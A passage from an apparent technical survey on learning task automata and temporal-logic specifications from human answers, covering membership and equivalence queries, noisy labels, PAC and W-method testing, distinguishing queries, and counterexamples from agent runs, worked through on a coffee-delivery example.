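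Conflicts are also rarer with yes-or-no labels. Ferreira and colleagues learn machines that produce an output after every event, so two traces that begin with the same events must have the same outputs for those events. If a person gives the rewards 0, 0, 0 for "c c o" and later 0, 0, 1, 0 for "c c o o", they contradict themselves about the third event, even though the learner never repeated a question. With one label per trace, a person can reject "c c o" and accept "c c o o" without contradiction, because some DFA fits any finite set of labels that doesn't give the same trace two labels. Asking when the task is completed, which already saves questions on the coffee task, would therefore also help the learner notice mistakes.

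### Dropping the answers that clash

A learner can detect more errors if it limits the size of the automaton. Suppose the limit is four states, which is enough for the coffee task. The person has wrongly rejected "c c o", answered L*'s other questions correctly, and now accepts "o c c o". The earlier answers show that a first visit to the office leaves the task in its starting state, so a four-state automaton must give "c c o" and "o c c o" the same label. The person gave them different labels, so no four-state automaton fits all the answers, and at least one answer must be wrong.

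Shah and colleagues use a constraint solver to find such clashes. When no candidate fits all the answers, the solver returns an "unsatisfiable core", a set of answers that cannot all be true. The learner either drops answers from this set until a candidate fits or shows the set to the person for correction. The same procedure handles circular preferences and cases where the person prefers a trace labelled bad to one labelled good.

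The core contains at least one error but doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the coffee example, every core includes both "c c o" and "o c c o", and dropping either restores consistency. If the learner drops "o c c o", it keeps the strange rule that a second coffee undoes the first. More answers would help the learner choose correctly. Every four-state automaton that rejects "c c o" is wrong about infinitely many other traces, so the learner would have to discard more and more true answers to keep the false one. A learner that removes as few answers as possible will therefore eventually drop "c c o", provided that the person makes few other errors and the limit on states is correct. If the limit is too low, the learner may discard true answers about a real exception.

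Shah and colleagues tested their method on one small language, the sixth of the Tomita languages, with a simulated teacher that gave wrong answers at rates of 0, 5, 10 and 20%. The learner, which could still make equivalence queries, needed more queries as the error rate rose.

### Random errors and consistent ones

A learner cannot catch persistent errors by repeating a question, but if the errors fall on traces at random, it can correct them by going with the majority of answers to related questions. Angluin and colleagues report that Dana Ron and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a polynomial-time algorithm of this kind, which learns DFAs approximately from membership queries even when the rate of random, persistent errors is high. Its guarantee holds for traces drawn from a uniform distribution.

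The standard algorithm tolerates much less noise. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, ran the discrimination-tree version on 50 random DFAs, using random traces in place of the equivalence query. A program flipped each trace's label with a fixed probability and gave the same label whenever the trace came up again. The traces averaged 99 events.

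| Labels flipped | Traces that the learned automaton misclassifies |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

Learning removed most of the noise when the error rate in the labels was below about 0.25%, but above that rate the learned automaton was less accurate than the labels it came from. A human teacher is unlikely to stay below 0.25%, but the target automata were several times larger than the one for the coffee task, and the learner asked far more questions than a person would answer. At an error rate of 0.25%, a teacher answers all of 29 questions correctly in 93% of runs.

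These random flips are a poor model of human error. People tend to go wrong on borderline cases or because they overlook an event, so their mistakes follow a pattern. Ye and colleagues also tested patterned errors, though not ones taken from people. They assigned a number to each event and made the teacher accept, in addition to the good traces, every trace whose numbers added up to zero or less. At every noise level, the learned automaton was on average further from the original than the faulty teacher was, and it was usually closer to the faulty teacher than to the original.

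If the pattern is a rule that a finite automaton can express, no method can detect the error from the answers alone. Suppose a person mistakenly believes that collecting a second coffee before the delivery ruins the task, and applies this rule to every trace. Another person might really want that rule. Both would give the same answers to every membership query, every repetition and every validity query, so the learner couldn't tell them apart. It couldn't detect the mistake from the size of the automaton either, because this rule also needs four states, with c leading from "carrying coffee" to "broken". Discovering the mistake would require information from outside the answers. For instance, the person could watch an agent lose its reward after passing the coffee machine twice.

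## Replacing the equivalence question by sampling and systematic tests

People who cannot judge whether an automaton is correct can usually label a single trace. The simplest substitute for an equivalence query is therefore a series of membership queries about traces on which the hypothesis might fail. If the person's label for any trace differs from the hypothesis's, the learner has a counterexample; otherwise it accepts the hypothesis. How much confidence the accepted hypothesis deserves depends on how the learner chose the traces.

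### Drawing traces at random

Random testing, which Angluin suggested for human experts, was already part of Knobe and Knobe's 1976 method for learning grammars. The designer chooses a distribution over traces, a tolerable error rate ε and a tolerable failure probability δ. For its i-th hypothesis, the learner draws up to

qᵢ = ⌈(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)⌉

traces independently from the distribution and asks the person to label them. At the first disagreement, it stops and treats the trace as a counterexample. If all qᵢ labels agree with the hypothesis, it returns the hypothesis.

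To see why this works, suppose that the i-th hypothesis errs on more than a fraction ε of traces. A single draw then agrees with it with probability less than 1 − ε. All qᵢ draws agree with probability less than

(1 − ε)^qᵢ ≤ e^(−ε·qᵢ) ≤ δ/2ⁱ.

The learner returns a bad hypothesis only if this happens in some round, so the total probability of failure is at most

δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ.

The term i · ln 2 halves the risk of accepting a bad hypothesis with each round, which gives the PAC guarantee for traces from the chosen distribution. Without the term, every round would carry the same risk δ, and a learner that went through many hypotheses would have many chances to accept a bad one.

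### What the tests cost a person

With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula allows up to 74 labels in the first round, 88 in the second and 102 in the third. A round with a wrong hypothesis usually ends early, but the last round produces no counterexample, so the person must supply every label. In the coffee task, the third hypothesis is correct. Confirming it takes 102 labels, whereas the classical observation table needed 43 questions and the more economical version 29.

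If the tests are random traces of five events, the first hypothesis, which rejects everything, misclassifies 10.7% of them, so the person needs to label about nine to find an error. The three-state hypothesis, in which a broken decoration only resets the task, misclassifies 13.2%, so finding an error takes about eight. Including the final round, the total is about 119 tests, but roughly 25 of them repeat an earlier test and can be answered from stored labels. At the 14 seconds that Cakmak and Thomaz's robot took to show one motion, the final round alone would take about 24 minutes.

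Larger tasks can require more test labels because L* may go through as many hypotheses as the target has states. Hsiung and colleagues, who use the same formula for their comparison-based learner, show that the total number of test labels grows with the square of the number of states. At ε = δ = 0.05, four rounds require up to 380 labels and 20 rounds about 4,100. Counterexamples found by sampling can also increase the number of questions in the rest of the learning. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, the learner asked for considerably more comparisons with sampled tests than with exact equivalence queries.

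Engineers who learn models of software rarely worry about needing this many tests, because they can label each one by running the black-box program. When the teacher is a person, every test is another question that person has to answer.

A designer can reduce the number of labels needed by accepting a weaker guarantee. Doubling ε to 0.1 cuts the third round to 51 labels. Another way is to test only the final formula, as Roy and Huang do after their learner has looked for mistakes by asking about traces that separate competing formulas. If P random tests all agree with a fixed hypothesis, its error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/P with confidence 1 − δ. For an error rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence, 60 tests are enough.

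All these numbers assume that the person never mislabels a test. Someone who slips on 5% of answers would label all 102 traces correctly only about 0.5% of the time, so a correct hypothesis would almost always fail its final round. L* would then process a false counterexample and add states that the task does not have. Asking again whenever a label disagrees with the hypothesis guards against slips, though not against errors the person makes consistently. A correct hypothesis would meet about five disagreements in the final round, and each would need only one or two more answers to reach a majority. Slips that hide a real counterexample matter less, and about 5% more tests would make up for them.

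### What the guarantee allows

The PAC guarantee can hold even when the automaton is wrong in a way that matters. Suppose the learner draws its tests uniformly from the 27 traces of three events. The three-state coffee hypothesis misclassifies only one of them, "x c o", so its error rate is 1/27, or 3.7%. Because this is below 5%, returning the automaton would satisfy the guarantee. The second round's 88 draws would include "x c o" about 96% of the time, but the formula does not guarantee this.

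The agent's behaviour can make this rare error common. If the shortest way to the coffee machine crosses a decoration, an agent trained on the three-state automaton has no reason to walk around it, because the automaton still rewards a later delivery. "x c o" would then make up 3.7% of the test traces but most of the agent's runs. Drawing the test traces from the agent's runs avoids this mismatch, though those runs change as the agent learns.

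The length of the test traces also matters. The following figures are for uniformly drawn events, with 74 tests of the hypothesis that rejects everything and 88 tests of the three-state hypothesis:

| Events per trace | Error rate, "reject everything" | Chance that it passes | Error rate, three states | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.8% | below 0.01% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 0.02% | 13.2% | below 0.01% |
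| 10 | 1.7% | 28% | 23.3% | below 0.01% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 98% | 25.0% | below 0.01% |

Long traces are good at exposing the error in the three-state hypothesis because they leave time for a delivery after an accident. But a random trace of 20 events almost always contains a broken decoration, so nearly every correct label is "bad", which matches the first hypothesis. The learner would stop there 98% of the time and return an automaton that never rewards the agent. Traces of five events work well for both hypotheses, but a designer who doesn't yet know the task can't work out the best length in advance. Hsiung and colleagues draw the length from a geometric distribution, which mixes many short traces with a few long ones.

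In the extreme case of Angluin's combination lock, finding a combination of n events exactly can take 2ⁿ − 1 questions, but Angluin showed that a PAC learner needs a number of random examples that grows only linearly with n. If none of them opens the lock, the learner can guess any combination it has not seen. With 20 events, a wrong guess misclassifies only two of about a million equally likely sequences. The PAC learner needs fewer examples because it is allowed to be wrong about the one sequence that earns the reward.

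Roy and Huang measured how often random tests catch real mistakes. They took formulas from a version of their learner that compares only three rivals at a time and sometimes stops too early, and used a simulated teacher to label the tests. When traces could contain any sequence of events, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas, and 30 tests exposed 38 of them. In simulated environments, where the tests were runs of an agent taking random actions, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas. Even 300 tests exposed only 21:

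| Environment | Wrong formulas | Exposed by 300 tests |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (find a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 15 | 15 |
| Office gridworld | 105 | 6 |
| Taxi | 15 | 0 |

The PAC guarantee held in these environments, since the wrong formulas that escaped detection had an estimated error rate of at most 0.2% on random runs. An agent moving at random hardly ever produced a run on which the wrong formula and the right one gave different results, whereas an agent trained to earn the reward would aim for particular sequences of events.

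### The W-method

Conformance testing uses the structure of the hypothesis to choose traces. Its classical technique is the W-method, which *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) credits to Chow and Vasilevskii. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, describe how it joins three parts into each test:

- The prefix leads to a state of the hypothesis. The method uses one prefix for each state.
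- The middle part is any sequence of at most d + 1 events, where d is the number of states that the target may have beyond those in the hypothesis.
- The suffix comes from a set that separates every two states of the hypothesis.

When the middle part is one event, the test follows a single arrow, and the suffixes check whether that arrow leads to the right state. Longer middle parts can reveal states that the hypothesis lacks. If the target has at most d more states than the hypothesis and every test result matches the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is correct for traces of any length.

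To prove this, suppose the hypothesis has n states and passes. The tests with an empty middle part show that the n prefixes lead to n different states of the target, because the suffixes give different results after each prefix. If the target has further states, adding one event to some trace that leads to a known state must reach a new one. There are at most d new states, so the prefixes followed by up to d events reach all of them. The middle part allows one more event, so the tests also follow every arrow from every state of the target, and the results after the suffixes confirm that each arrow leads where the hypothesis predicts.

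For the three-state coffee hypothesis, the prefixes are λ, "c" and "c o", and the suffixes are λ and "o". If the learner allows no extra state, the middle part has at most one event, and the tests are exactly the cells of the observation table. The person has already labelled all these cells, so the tests can't reveal anything new. With one extra state, there are 13 middle parts of at most two events, which gives 3 · 13 · 2 = 78 tests. One of them combines the prefix λ, the middle part "x c" and the suffix "o" to make "x c o", the counterexample the learner needs.

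The 78 tests contain only 52 different traces, and the table already supplies labels for 17 of them, so the person has at most 35 left to label. If the learner tries shorter traces first, it reaches "x c o" by the 14th question.

The correct four-state automaton has to pass all its tests. The table below shows how many labels that takes:

| Extra states allowed | Tests | Different traces | Labels still needed |
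|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 31 | 0 |
| 1 | 156 | 94 | 63 |
| 2 | 480 | 283 | 252 |
| 3 | 1,452 | 850 | 819 |

If the learner allows one extra state throughout and tries shorter traces first, every question in the run is about one of those 94 traces. A person can therefore teach the coffee task with 94 labels and no equivalence queries, fewer than the 102 labels in the last round of random testing alone. The result is exact for any target with at most one state more than the hypothesis.

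Each further extra state roughly triples the number of traces, because there are three events. For a hypothesis with n states, w separating suffixes and k events, the number of tests before removing duplicates is

n · w · (1 + k + k² + … + k^(d+1)).

Since the method needs fewer than n nonempty suffixes, this is at most of the order of n² · k^(d+1), the bound that *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives. Newer methods do better in experiments but cannot improve on that bound in the worst case. The partial W-method, for instance, uses only the suffixes that separate the expected state from the others, as *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* explains, but it still has to try all the middle parts.

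The exponential growth makes a large alphabet a serious problem. Six propositions produce 64 events, and with that many, a four-state hypothesis with three suffixes would need 49,932 tests to allow for one extra state. The sample size in Angluin's formula doesn't depend on the alphabet, but a random trace becomes less likely to contain the few events that matter as the alphabet grows.

The learner also has to guess d. Suppose the agent must collect coffee, then mail, and then go to the office. The first hypothesis again rejects everything, and with one extra state allowed, the W-method tests it only on traces of at most two events. These traces are all bad, so the learner would stop and return an automaton that never accepts. Asking the person for one good trace at the start would prevent this failure, but it would not reveal an exception that takes several more states to express.

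### Random, systematic and mixed tests

The order of the tests can make a large difference while the hypothesis is still wrong, but not in the final round, when the person has to label all of them. Of the 35 unlabelled traces for the three-state coffee hypothesis, three are counterexamples: "x c o", "c x c o" and "c o x c o". If the tests were in random order, the person would reach the first counterexample after nine labels on average.

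Kruger and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in software testing in which randomised methods beat a variety of fixed orders on average, because they spread the tests more widely. A randomised W-method keeps the prefixes and suffixes but draws the length of the middle part at random, without an upper limit, so it can find a mistake that a fixed bound would miss. However, it never reaches a point at which it has tested everything, so it is complete only in the limit.

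The advantage of this method over drawing every event at random is that each test starts from a state of the hypothesis. A test that starts with "c o" always checks what happens after a delivery, while a random trace of 20 events usually includes a broken decoration before any delivery. However, the PAC guarantee applies only to the distribution of the tests, so error rates measured on W-method tests don't carry over to the traces an agent will produce.

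Kruger and colleagues also make the test suites smaller by using fewer events in the middle part. In their example, a vending machine has buttons for coffee, espresso and tea and a slot for coins. In the current hypothesis, the espresso and tea buttons never change anything. With two extra states allowed, the normal method produces 112 tests. If the middle part contains only coffee and coins, 12 tests remain, and they still include a counterexample. The smaller suite can miss a mistake, though, if a button that seems useless matters in a state the learner has not yet found.

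Since nobody knows in advance which events are safe to leave out, their method combines the full suite with several smaller ones. At first it chooses each suite equally often. When a suite produces a counterexample, the method chooses it more often in later rounds but still sometimes tries the others.

They tested the mixture on 23 models of components from lithography machines, which print patterns on computer chips. The models had 25 to 289 states and 10 to 177 distinct inputs. They ran each method 50 times per model, with up to 100 million inputs per run. The mixture learned 12 of the models in at least 80% of runs, compared with three for a standard randomised method. It helped little on small and medium-sized models. A task that someone teaches by answering questions would belong with the small models, and a run with two or three counterexamples gives little evidence about which suite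 works best.

### Cutting tests short at an error

Many tests continue after their outcome is settled. In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) study systems in which every output after an error is another error, as when a network connection has closed. They cut each test off at the first error that the hypothesis predicts, because if the system behaves as predicted up to that point, the rest of the test can't reveal anything new. They prove that the shorter tests are as complete as the originals for these systems. Cutting also turns many tests into duplicates.

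A broken decoration is an error in this sense. If the task ends at the delivery, testing can treat the delivery as an error too, because nothing that follows can change the result. The person has to mark when a trace is completed or ruined, as in the version of the coffee task that needs only seven questions. With one extra state allowed, the W-method then needs only nine traces to test the correct automaton. The learner already knows the results of four, so the person has to give only five answers instead of 63, for "o x", "c c x", "o c o", "o o o" and "c c c o". If the learner tries shorter traces first, the whole run takes 14 answers instead of 94.

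Some of this saving comes from the marks, which give the learner information about every earlier point in the trace. But the tests also stop at the mark, so they can't reveal that someone has wrongly marked a trace as ruined.

A designer who knows in advance which sequences cause errors can reduce the querying further. Kruger and colleagues gave the learner this knowledge as a "reference", an automaton that accepts the sequences without errors. The learner could then stop a test just before a known error. The largest lithography model they tested had 115 states. With a complete and correct reference, the learner needed an average of 8,368 symbols, counting the length of each query plus one. A learner that used only the fact that errors persist had found 73 states when it reached the limit of a million symbols, and the standard L# algorithm had found 27.

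The researchers then gave the learner faulty references for TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. They made one by redirecting four arrows in a correct reference and inferred another from 10,000 random traces. A learner that treated every error listed in the reference as correct ended with the wrong model in 55.6% and 87.1% of runs, respectively. When the learner also treated the list of errors as complete, those rates rose to 100% and 95.1%.

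If the designer is unsure about the reference, the learner can mix tests that rely on it with tests that assume only that errors persist. Kruger and colleagues proved that this mixture remains complete even if the reference is wrong, as long as errors persist. The reference can then help the learner find counterexamples sooner, but it no longer shortens the last round, because the learner has to run all the tests that don't rely on the reference before accepting the hypothesis. A human teacher would have to label every one of these tests that stored answers don't cover.

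## Asking the person to judge a hypothesis or to separate two rivals

Once a learner has the correct automaton for the coffee task, confirming it takes 63 more labels with the W-method and 102 with random tests. A person who could confirm the automaton by looking at its four states would make these labels unnecessary. Researchers disagree about whether people can do this.

### The dispute over the equivalence query

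In Mäkinen and Systä's *Minimally Adequate Teacher Designs Software* (2000), the teacher is a software designer who wants a state machine for one component of a system. They argued that the designer can easily say whether a sequence of events is possible, because she must already have a general idea of how the system behaves. They called equivalence queries "a bit more demanding" but expected an experienced designer with minimal formal training to find them easy too.

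In one of Mäkinen and Systä's examples, the designer of an alarm clock rejects a machine that lets the clock buzz when nobody has set an alarm, and returns a sequence of events that shows the fault. In another, the designer of a bank's software rejects a machine with no path for a wrong password or an invalid account, and supplies both cases. Mäkinen and Systä made up these answers, so the examples show what a good teacher would do, but not how often real designers do it. They also conceded that a designer with an exact definition of the machine would not need their program. A designer who does need it can therefore only check a proposal by rule of thumb, and may make errors or change her mind.

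Dupont, Lambeau and colleagues (2008), in *The QSM Algorithm and Its Application to Software Behavior Model Induction*, called it unrealistic to expect such a well-informed end user. Their own tool uses only membership queries, which they suggested may well be enough in practice. They cited Angluin's 1981 result that a polynomial number of membership queries is enough if the learner starts with a representative sample of good traces. In the coffee task, the single trace "c o" would be such a sample, since it passes through every state from which the agent can still succeed. But the learner can't check that the sample is representative. Someone has to confirm that the task has no further stages, which is part of answering an equivalence query.

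One group had designers in mind, and the other had end users, who have less training. Roy and Huang, who leave the query out, also write about non-experts. None of the three papers measured how well people answer the query.

### How well people check a specification

The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Siu and colleagues, which used the game capture the flag. Each participant saw 30 specifications and had to decide, for each one, whether every plan that satisfied it would win, whether it allowed a loss, or whether no plan could satisfy it. Participants earned money for each correct answer.

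Overall accuracy was 45%, and participants were strongly biased towards approval. They approved valid specifications significantly more often than they rejected them, and did the same with specifications that allowed a loss. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who checked the three-state coffee automaton this way would follow "c o", see that the automaton accepts it, and approve. They would miss the automaton's fault, which is that the agent can break a decoration and start again, because it shows up only in runs that someone looking for a winning plan would not think to try.

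Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28), and the 13 participants who knew the field well were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The specifications were shown as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, which are the closest of the three to a drawn automaton. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy.

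In a 2024 follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Isabelle Hurley, Siu and colleagues tried to improve people's performance with active learning, which here means teaching people by having them practise the skill. Average accuracy was 65%, and it did not differ significantly between people who had no such practice, practice alone, or practice with feedback.

These participants were checking someone else's rules for a game they had just learned, and a person with their own task in mind might do better. But an equivalence query is harder in other ways, because the person must also notice good traces that the hypothesis rejects, and must produce a counterexample.

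Translating a formula into English doesn't remove the difficulty, because people misread the words too. Greenman and colleagues asked participants whether a single given trace satisfied a given formula. In one group of students, 64 of 513 answers showed a specific misconception, as did 4 of 116 answers from researchers. The most common misconception was that "x until y" can hold even if y never happens. In temporal logic, "no office visit until coffee" also requires the agent to collect coffee at some point. A person who approved that sentence might accept an agent that stands still all day, even though this violates the formula.

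### Smaller questions about a hypothesis

A person who can't certify a whole automaton may still be able to check part of it, for example by going through the diagram arrow by arrow. L* identifies its states only by rows of 0s and 1s, so someone who understands the task has to supply names such as "carrying coffee". Without names, a program can describe each arrow by a short trace that leads to it. One of the nine arrows in the three-state coffee hypothesis would be described as "If the agent breaks a decoration at the very start, it is as if nothing had happened."

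A person who disagrees with this sentence has found the fault. L* still needs a counterexample, because the disagreement doesn't show which continuation of "x" the hypothesis misclassifies. If L* tries the continuations shortest first, it finds the counterexample "x c o" with its fourth new question. The W-method, which has to test every arrow, took 14. The bias towards approval could also affect this kind of check, since most of the nine sentences are true.

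The person can also watch behaviour that the hypothesis accepts. The three-state hypothesis accepts 58 of the 243 traces of five events, and 32 of those 58 include a broken decoration. An accepted trace chosen at random therefore exposes the fault 55% of the time, compared with 13% for a trace chosen from all 243. This check can't reveal good traces that the hypothesis rejects, and it can't be used on the first hypothesis in the coffee task, which rejects every trace.

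The person can also state one rule and have a program check the hypothesis against it. If they say "the agent must never step on a decoration", the program can search for an accepted trace that breaks the rule. The shortest is "x c o". Under the rule this trace should be rejected, so the learner gets a counterexample without asking the person to label a trace. The person only has to be right about one requirement, but they have to mean it literally, and someone who merely prefers intact decorations might state the same rule.

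Siu and colleagues proposed avoiding the bias in another way, by showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid. A learner can instead show only a trace on which the specifications disagree.

Mayer, Soares and colleagues compared inspection with questions of this kind in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (2015). Participants used a tool that wrote small programs to extract data from text files. In one version, they could browse the candidate programs, paraphrased in English. In the other, the tool asked what the output should be at places in the file where the candidates disagreed. Both versions significantly reduced errors without taking more time. Participants were slightly more confident in their results with the questions. This surprised the researchers because earlier users had asked to see the programs.

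### Finding a trace that separates two candidates

To ask such questions, the learner keeps a version space, the set of all candidates that fit the answers so far. Suppose L* has reached its three-state hypothesis for the coffee task, and the learner also knows that breaking a decoration either resets the task or ruins it. The effect could differ between the three states "no coffee yet", "carrying coffee" and "delivered", so there are 2³ = 8 candidates. All eight fit the 17 labels collected so far.

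The current hypothesis is the automaton in which x always resets the task. As its rival, the learner picks the one in which x is always forbidden. It then follows both automata at once, trying shorter traces before longer ones, until one accepts and the other rejects:

| Trace | If x resets the task | If x is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| λ | no coffee yet | no coffee yet |
| x | no coffee yet | broken |
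| x c | carrying coffee | broken |
| x c o | delivered (accepts) | broken (rejects) |

The person sees only "x c o" and answers "bad". The answer rules out the hypothesis and the three other candidates in which an accident at the start resets the task. The rival becomes the new hypothesis, and four candidates are left.

The learner now compares it with a candidate in which x resets the task only from "carrying coffee". They first disagree on "c x c o", and the person again answers "bad". The last rival resets the task only after a delivery, and the person's answer about "c o x c o" rules it out. After three answers, only the correct automaton is left, and the person has not read an automaton or looked for a counterexample.

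L* asked 27 membership queries and two equivalence queries at the same stage. Most of the saving comes from assuming that x can do only two things. If the learner had to consider every automaton with up to four states, many more candidates would fit the first 17 labels.

### Why this works in a bounded class

Roy and Huang prove that the method identifies the target if the version space starts with a finite class that contains it. The argument has three steps:

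- Every question separates the hypothesis from a rival, so either answer eliminates at least one of them.
- Correct answers never eliminate the target.
- If no trace separates the hypothesis from a rival, the two are equivalent, and the learner can discard the rival without asking anything.

The process ends when every remaining candidate is equivalent to the hypothesis. The target is still among them, so the hypothesis is equivalent to the target. If the class contains N candidates that differ in meaning, the learner asks at most N − 1 questions. For the eight coffee automata this bound is seven, but three questions are enough because each answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates.

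Sometimes the learner needs N − 1 questions, as with Angluin's combination lock, where each "no" eliminates only one combination. With distinguishing queries, the teacher doesn't have to be able to judge automata, but some classes are still hard to learn.

The proof also fails if the target lies outside the class. Suppose the person lets the agent start again after one broken decoration but not after a second. None of the eight candidates expresses this rule. The person would call "x c o", "c x c o" and "c o x c o" good, since each contains only one broken decoration, and the learner would return the automaton in which x always resets the task. That automaton is wrong about "x x c o", but the learner would never ask about it because no remaining candidate labels that string differently. If the person had labeled "x x c o" as well, no candidate would have fitted all the answers, and this would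 have shown that the learner needed a larger class.

The set of all DFAs is infinite, so a learner can't start with all of them. Shah and colleagues search for the smallest automaton that fits, but still assume an equivalence query to guarantee that the result is right. Limiting the size of the candidates involves the same kind of guess as setting the number of extra states in the W-method.

The method is also sensitive to wrong answers. If the person answers "good" to "x c o" by mistake, the learner deletes the correct automaton. The next two answers won't reveal the error, because each concerns a different arrow. The learner ends with an automaton in which a run can still succeed after an accident before the first coffee. The questions don't overlap, which keeps their number small but leaves the learner no way to check one answer against another.

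### Roy and Huang's experiments

Roy and Huang apply the method to LTLf formulas. Their learner first collects ten labelled traces. It then lists the formulas that fit them, starting with the smallest, and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis. To separate two formulas, it checks a stock of short traces before starting a full search.

They tested it in 5,540 runs on 36 target formulas, with a simulated teacher that never made a mistake. For 20 of the targets, the learner could ask about any sequence over three propositions, and for the other 16 it could ask only about feasible runs in four simulated environments. The targets ranged in size from 2 to 7, counting operators and propositions.

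When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it identified the target in all runs, apart from differences that no permitted trace could reveal. After the initial ten traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when any sequence was allowed and 2.5 in the environments. When any sequence was allowed, the average total rose from 10.6 labels for targets of size 2 to 20.9 for those of size 7, where the worst run took 32. For the largest targets, the learner generated up to 5.1 million formulas, many of them equivalent. If all had differed in meaning, finding the target would have taken 23 questions even if each question had ruled out half of the remaining formulas.

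Comparing all the rivals costs computing time but few extra labels. The version that looked at only three rivals in each round, and stopped if none of them led to a question, saved at most 3.8 labels on average. How often it found the target depended on which rivals it looked at first:

| Order in which the learner considers rivals | Targets found, any sequence (of 100 runs) | Targets found, environments (of 80 runs) |
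|---|---|---|
| Smallest formula first | 92 | 40 |
| Most similar behaviour first | 64 | 40 |
| Least similar behaviour first | 100 | 41 |
| Most even split of the candidates first | 100 | 64 |

The learner failed when all three rivals were equivalent to the hypothesis. This is most likely when the learner checks the most similar formulas first. Such duplicates are especially common in environments. In the office gridworld, for example, a formula that requires the agent to start in a marked cell can never hold, so it is equivalent to "false". A learner that compared every rival discarded about 300 duplicates per run in the environments without showing them to the person.

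Computing time and memory limit the size of the formulas. Runs for targets of size 7 took about eight seconds on average when the learner searched formulas up to size 8. Extending the search to size 9 produced 31.4 million formulas in one run, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The researchers also set the limit on formula size to one more than the size of the target, an advantage that a real learner would lack. As future work, Roy and Huang list removing this advantage, handling wrong labels and testing with people.

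### Hints in plain language

A label shows that a run is bad but not why. Roy and Huang therefore let the learner ask the person for a hint, at two levels of detail. At the first level, it asks what kind of problem there is: something happens that shouldn't, something is missing, events come in the wrong order, a task is unfinished, or something happens too often or not often enough. The person can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". At the second level, the person states a requirement, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", and a translator, perhaps a language model, turns it into a formula. Roy and Huang assumed the translation was correct and did not test it.

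In the coffee task, a person could say that stepping on a decoration shouldn't happen. Seven of the eight candidates accept some trace with a broken decoration, so this requirement alone singles out the correct automaton and replaces all three questions.

The learner can use a hint to rank the candidates, so that it considers formulas of the suggested kind first but keeps the rest. Alternatively, it can prune them and search only formulas that fit the hint, unless none of these agrees with the labels. The table shows the effect of hints at the first level when the learner compared every rival. The label counts include the ten initial traces.

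| Hint | Labels, any sequence | Labels, environments | Targets found, any sequence | Targets found, environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 12.5 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct, for ranking | 16.0 | 12.4 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct, for pruning | 14.6 | 10.5 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong, for ranking | 15.7 | 12.6 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong, for pruning | 13.7 | 8.8 | 74 of 100 | 43 of 80 |

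With pruning, correct hints saved up to 16% of the labels and wrong hints did harm. Without pruning, hints did neither. A wrong requirement at the second level did more harm than a wrong hint, and the learner ended with the right formula in only 58 of 100 runs. Correct requirements saved about two labels per run on the targets for which the simulated teacher could give one.

These counts leave out the effort of giving the hint. Someone who considers all five kinds of problem to save two labels may not save time. The simulated teacher also gave ideal answers. At the second level, it chose from a fixed list of patterns the strongest requirement that followed from the target without being equivalent to it, whereas a person would say whatever came to mind. Until someone measures how often people's hints are wrong, it is safer to use them for ranking, though this saves almost nothing when the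 learner compares every rival.

### Earlier learners of temporal formulas

The learner in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019) also produces a formula meant to be readable by people, and it does so by interacting with an oracle. According to Roy and Huang, it finds the smallest formula that fits the examples, asks an equivalence query, and solves a new constraint problem after each counterexample. This suits a teacher that can compare formulas automatically. A human teacher would have to judge whether the formula is correct, which most of Siu and colleagues' participants did badly, and then supply a counterexample if it is wrong.

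Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar came closer to a method for ordinary users in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (2020). As Roy and Huang describe it, a user instructing a robot gives one example trace and a description in plain language. The program uses these to compute a small set of candidate formulas, and the user then assesses behaviours on which the candidates differ. The method doesn't need an equivalence query, but it computes the candidates only once, so if the right formula isn't among them, the user's answers can only narrow the choice to a wrong one.

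Roy and Huang avoid this problem by keeping every formula up to a size limit, which means handling millions of them. They also ask for plain-language information during the learning instead of at the start, when the person may not yet know which details matter. Someone describing the coffee task for the first time might not mention decorations, but would probably mention them after seeing a run that breaks one.

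## Finding counterexamples from the agent's own runs and rewards

An agent in training produces thousands of runs, and in some of them it will break decorations. If the environment provides the reward, the learner can find counterexamples in these runs without asking anyone. The agent acts as if the current hypothesis were correct, and the hypothesis predicts a reward for every event. When the agent receives a different reward, the trace up to that point is a counterexample. For instance, the three-state coffee hypothesis treats a broken decoration as a reset and predicts a reward of 1 at the end of "x c o". The agent receives 0, and L* uses the trace to add the missing fourth state.

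Membership queries are harder to answer in this way. A person can label "x c o" by reading it, but the environment rewards only what the agent has done, so the agent must produce every trace that L* queries. In the classical run on the coffee task, 29 of the 43 queried traces include a broken decoration. Rens and colleagues leave open how an agent could learn this way safely where mistakes are dangerous.

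### Reproducing a trace by trial and error

In Gaon and Brafman's algorithm, L* directs the agent's learning. When L* asks a membership query, the agent performs the actions of the queried trace in order. If a random outcome makes the run depart from that trace, the agent explores for the rest of the episode, and the program stores that run too. When L* proposes a hypothesis, the program first searches the stored runs for a counterexample. If it finds none, the agent adds the hypothesis automaton's state to its own and keeps learning until a reward contradicts the hypothesis or time runs out.

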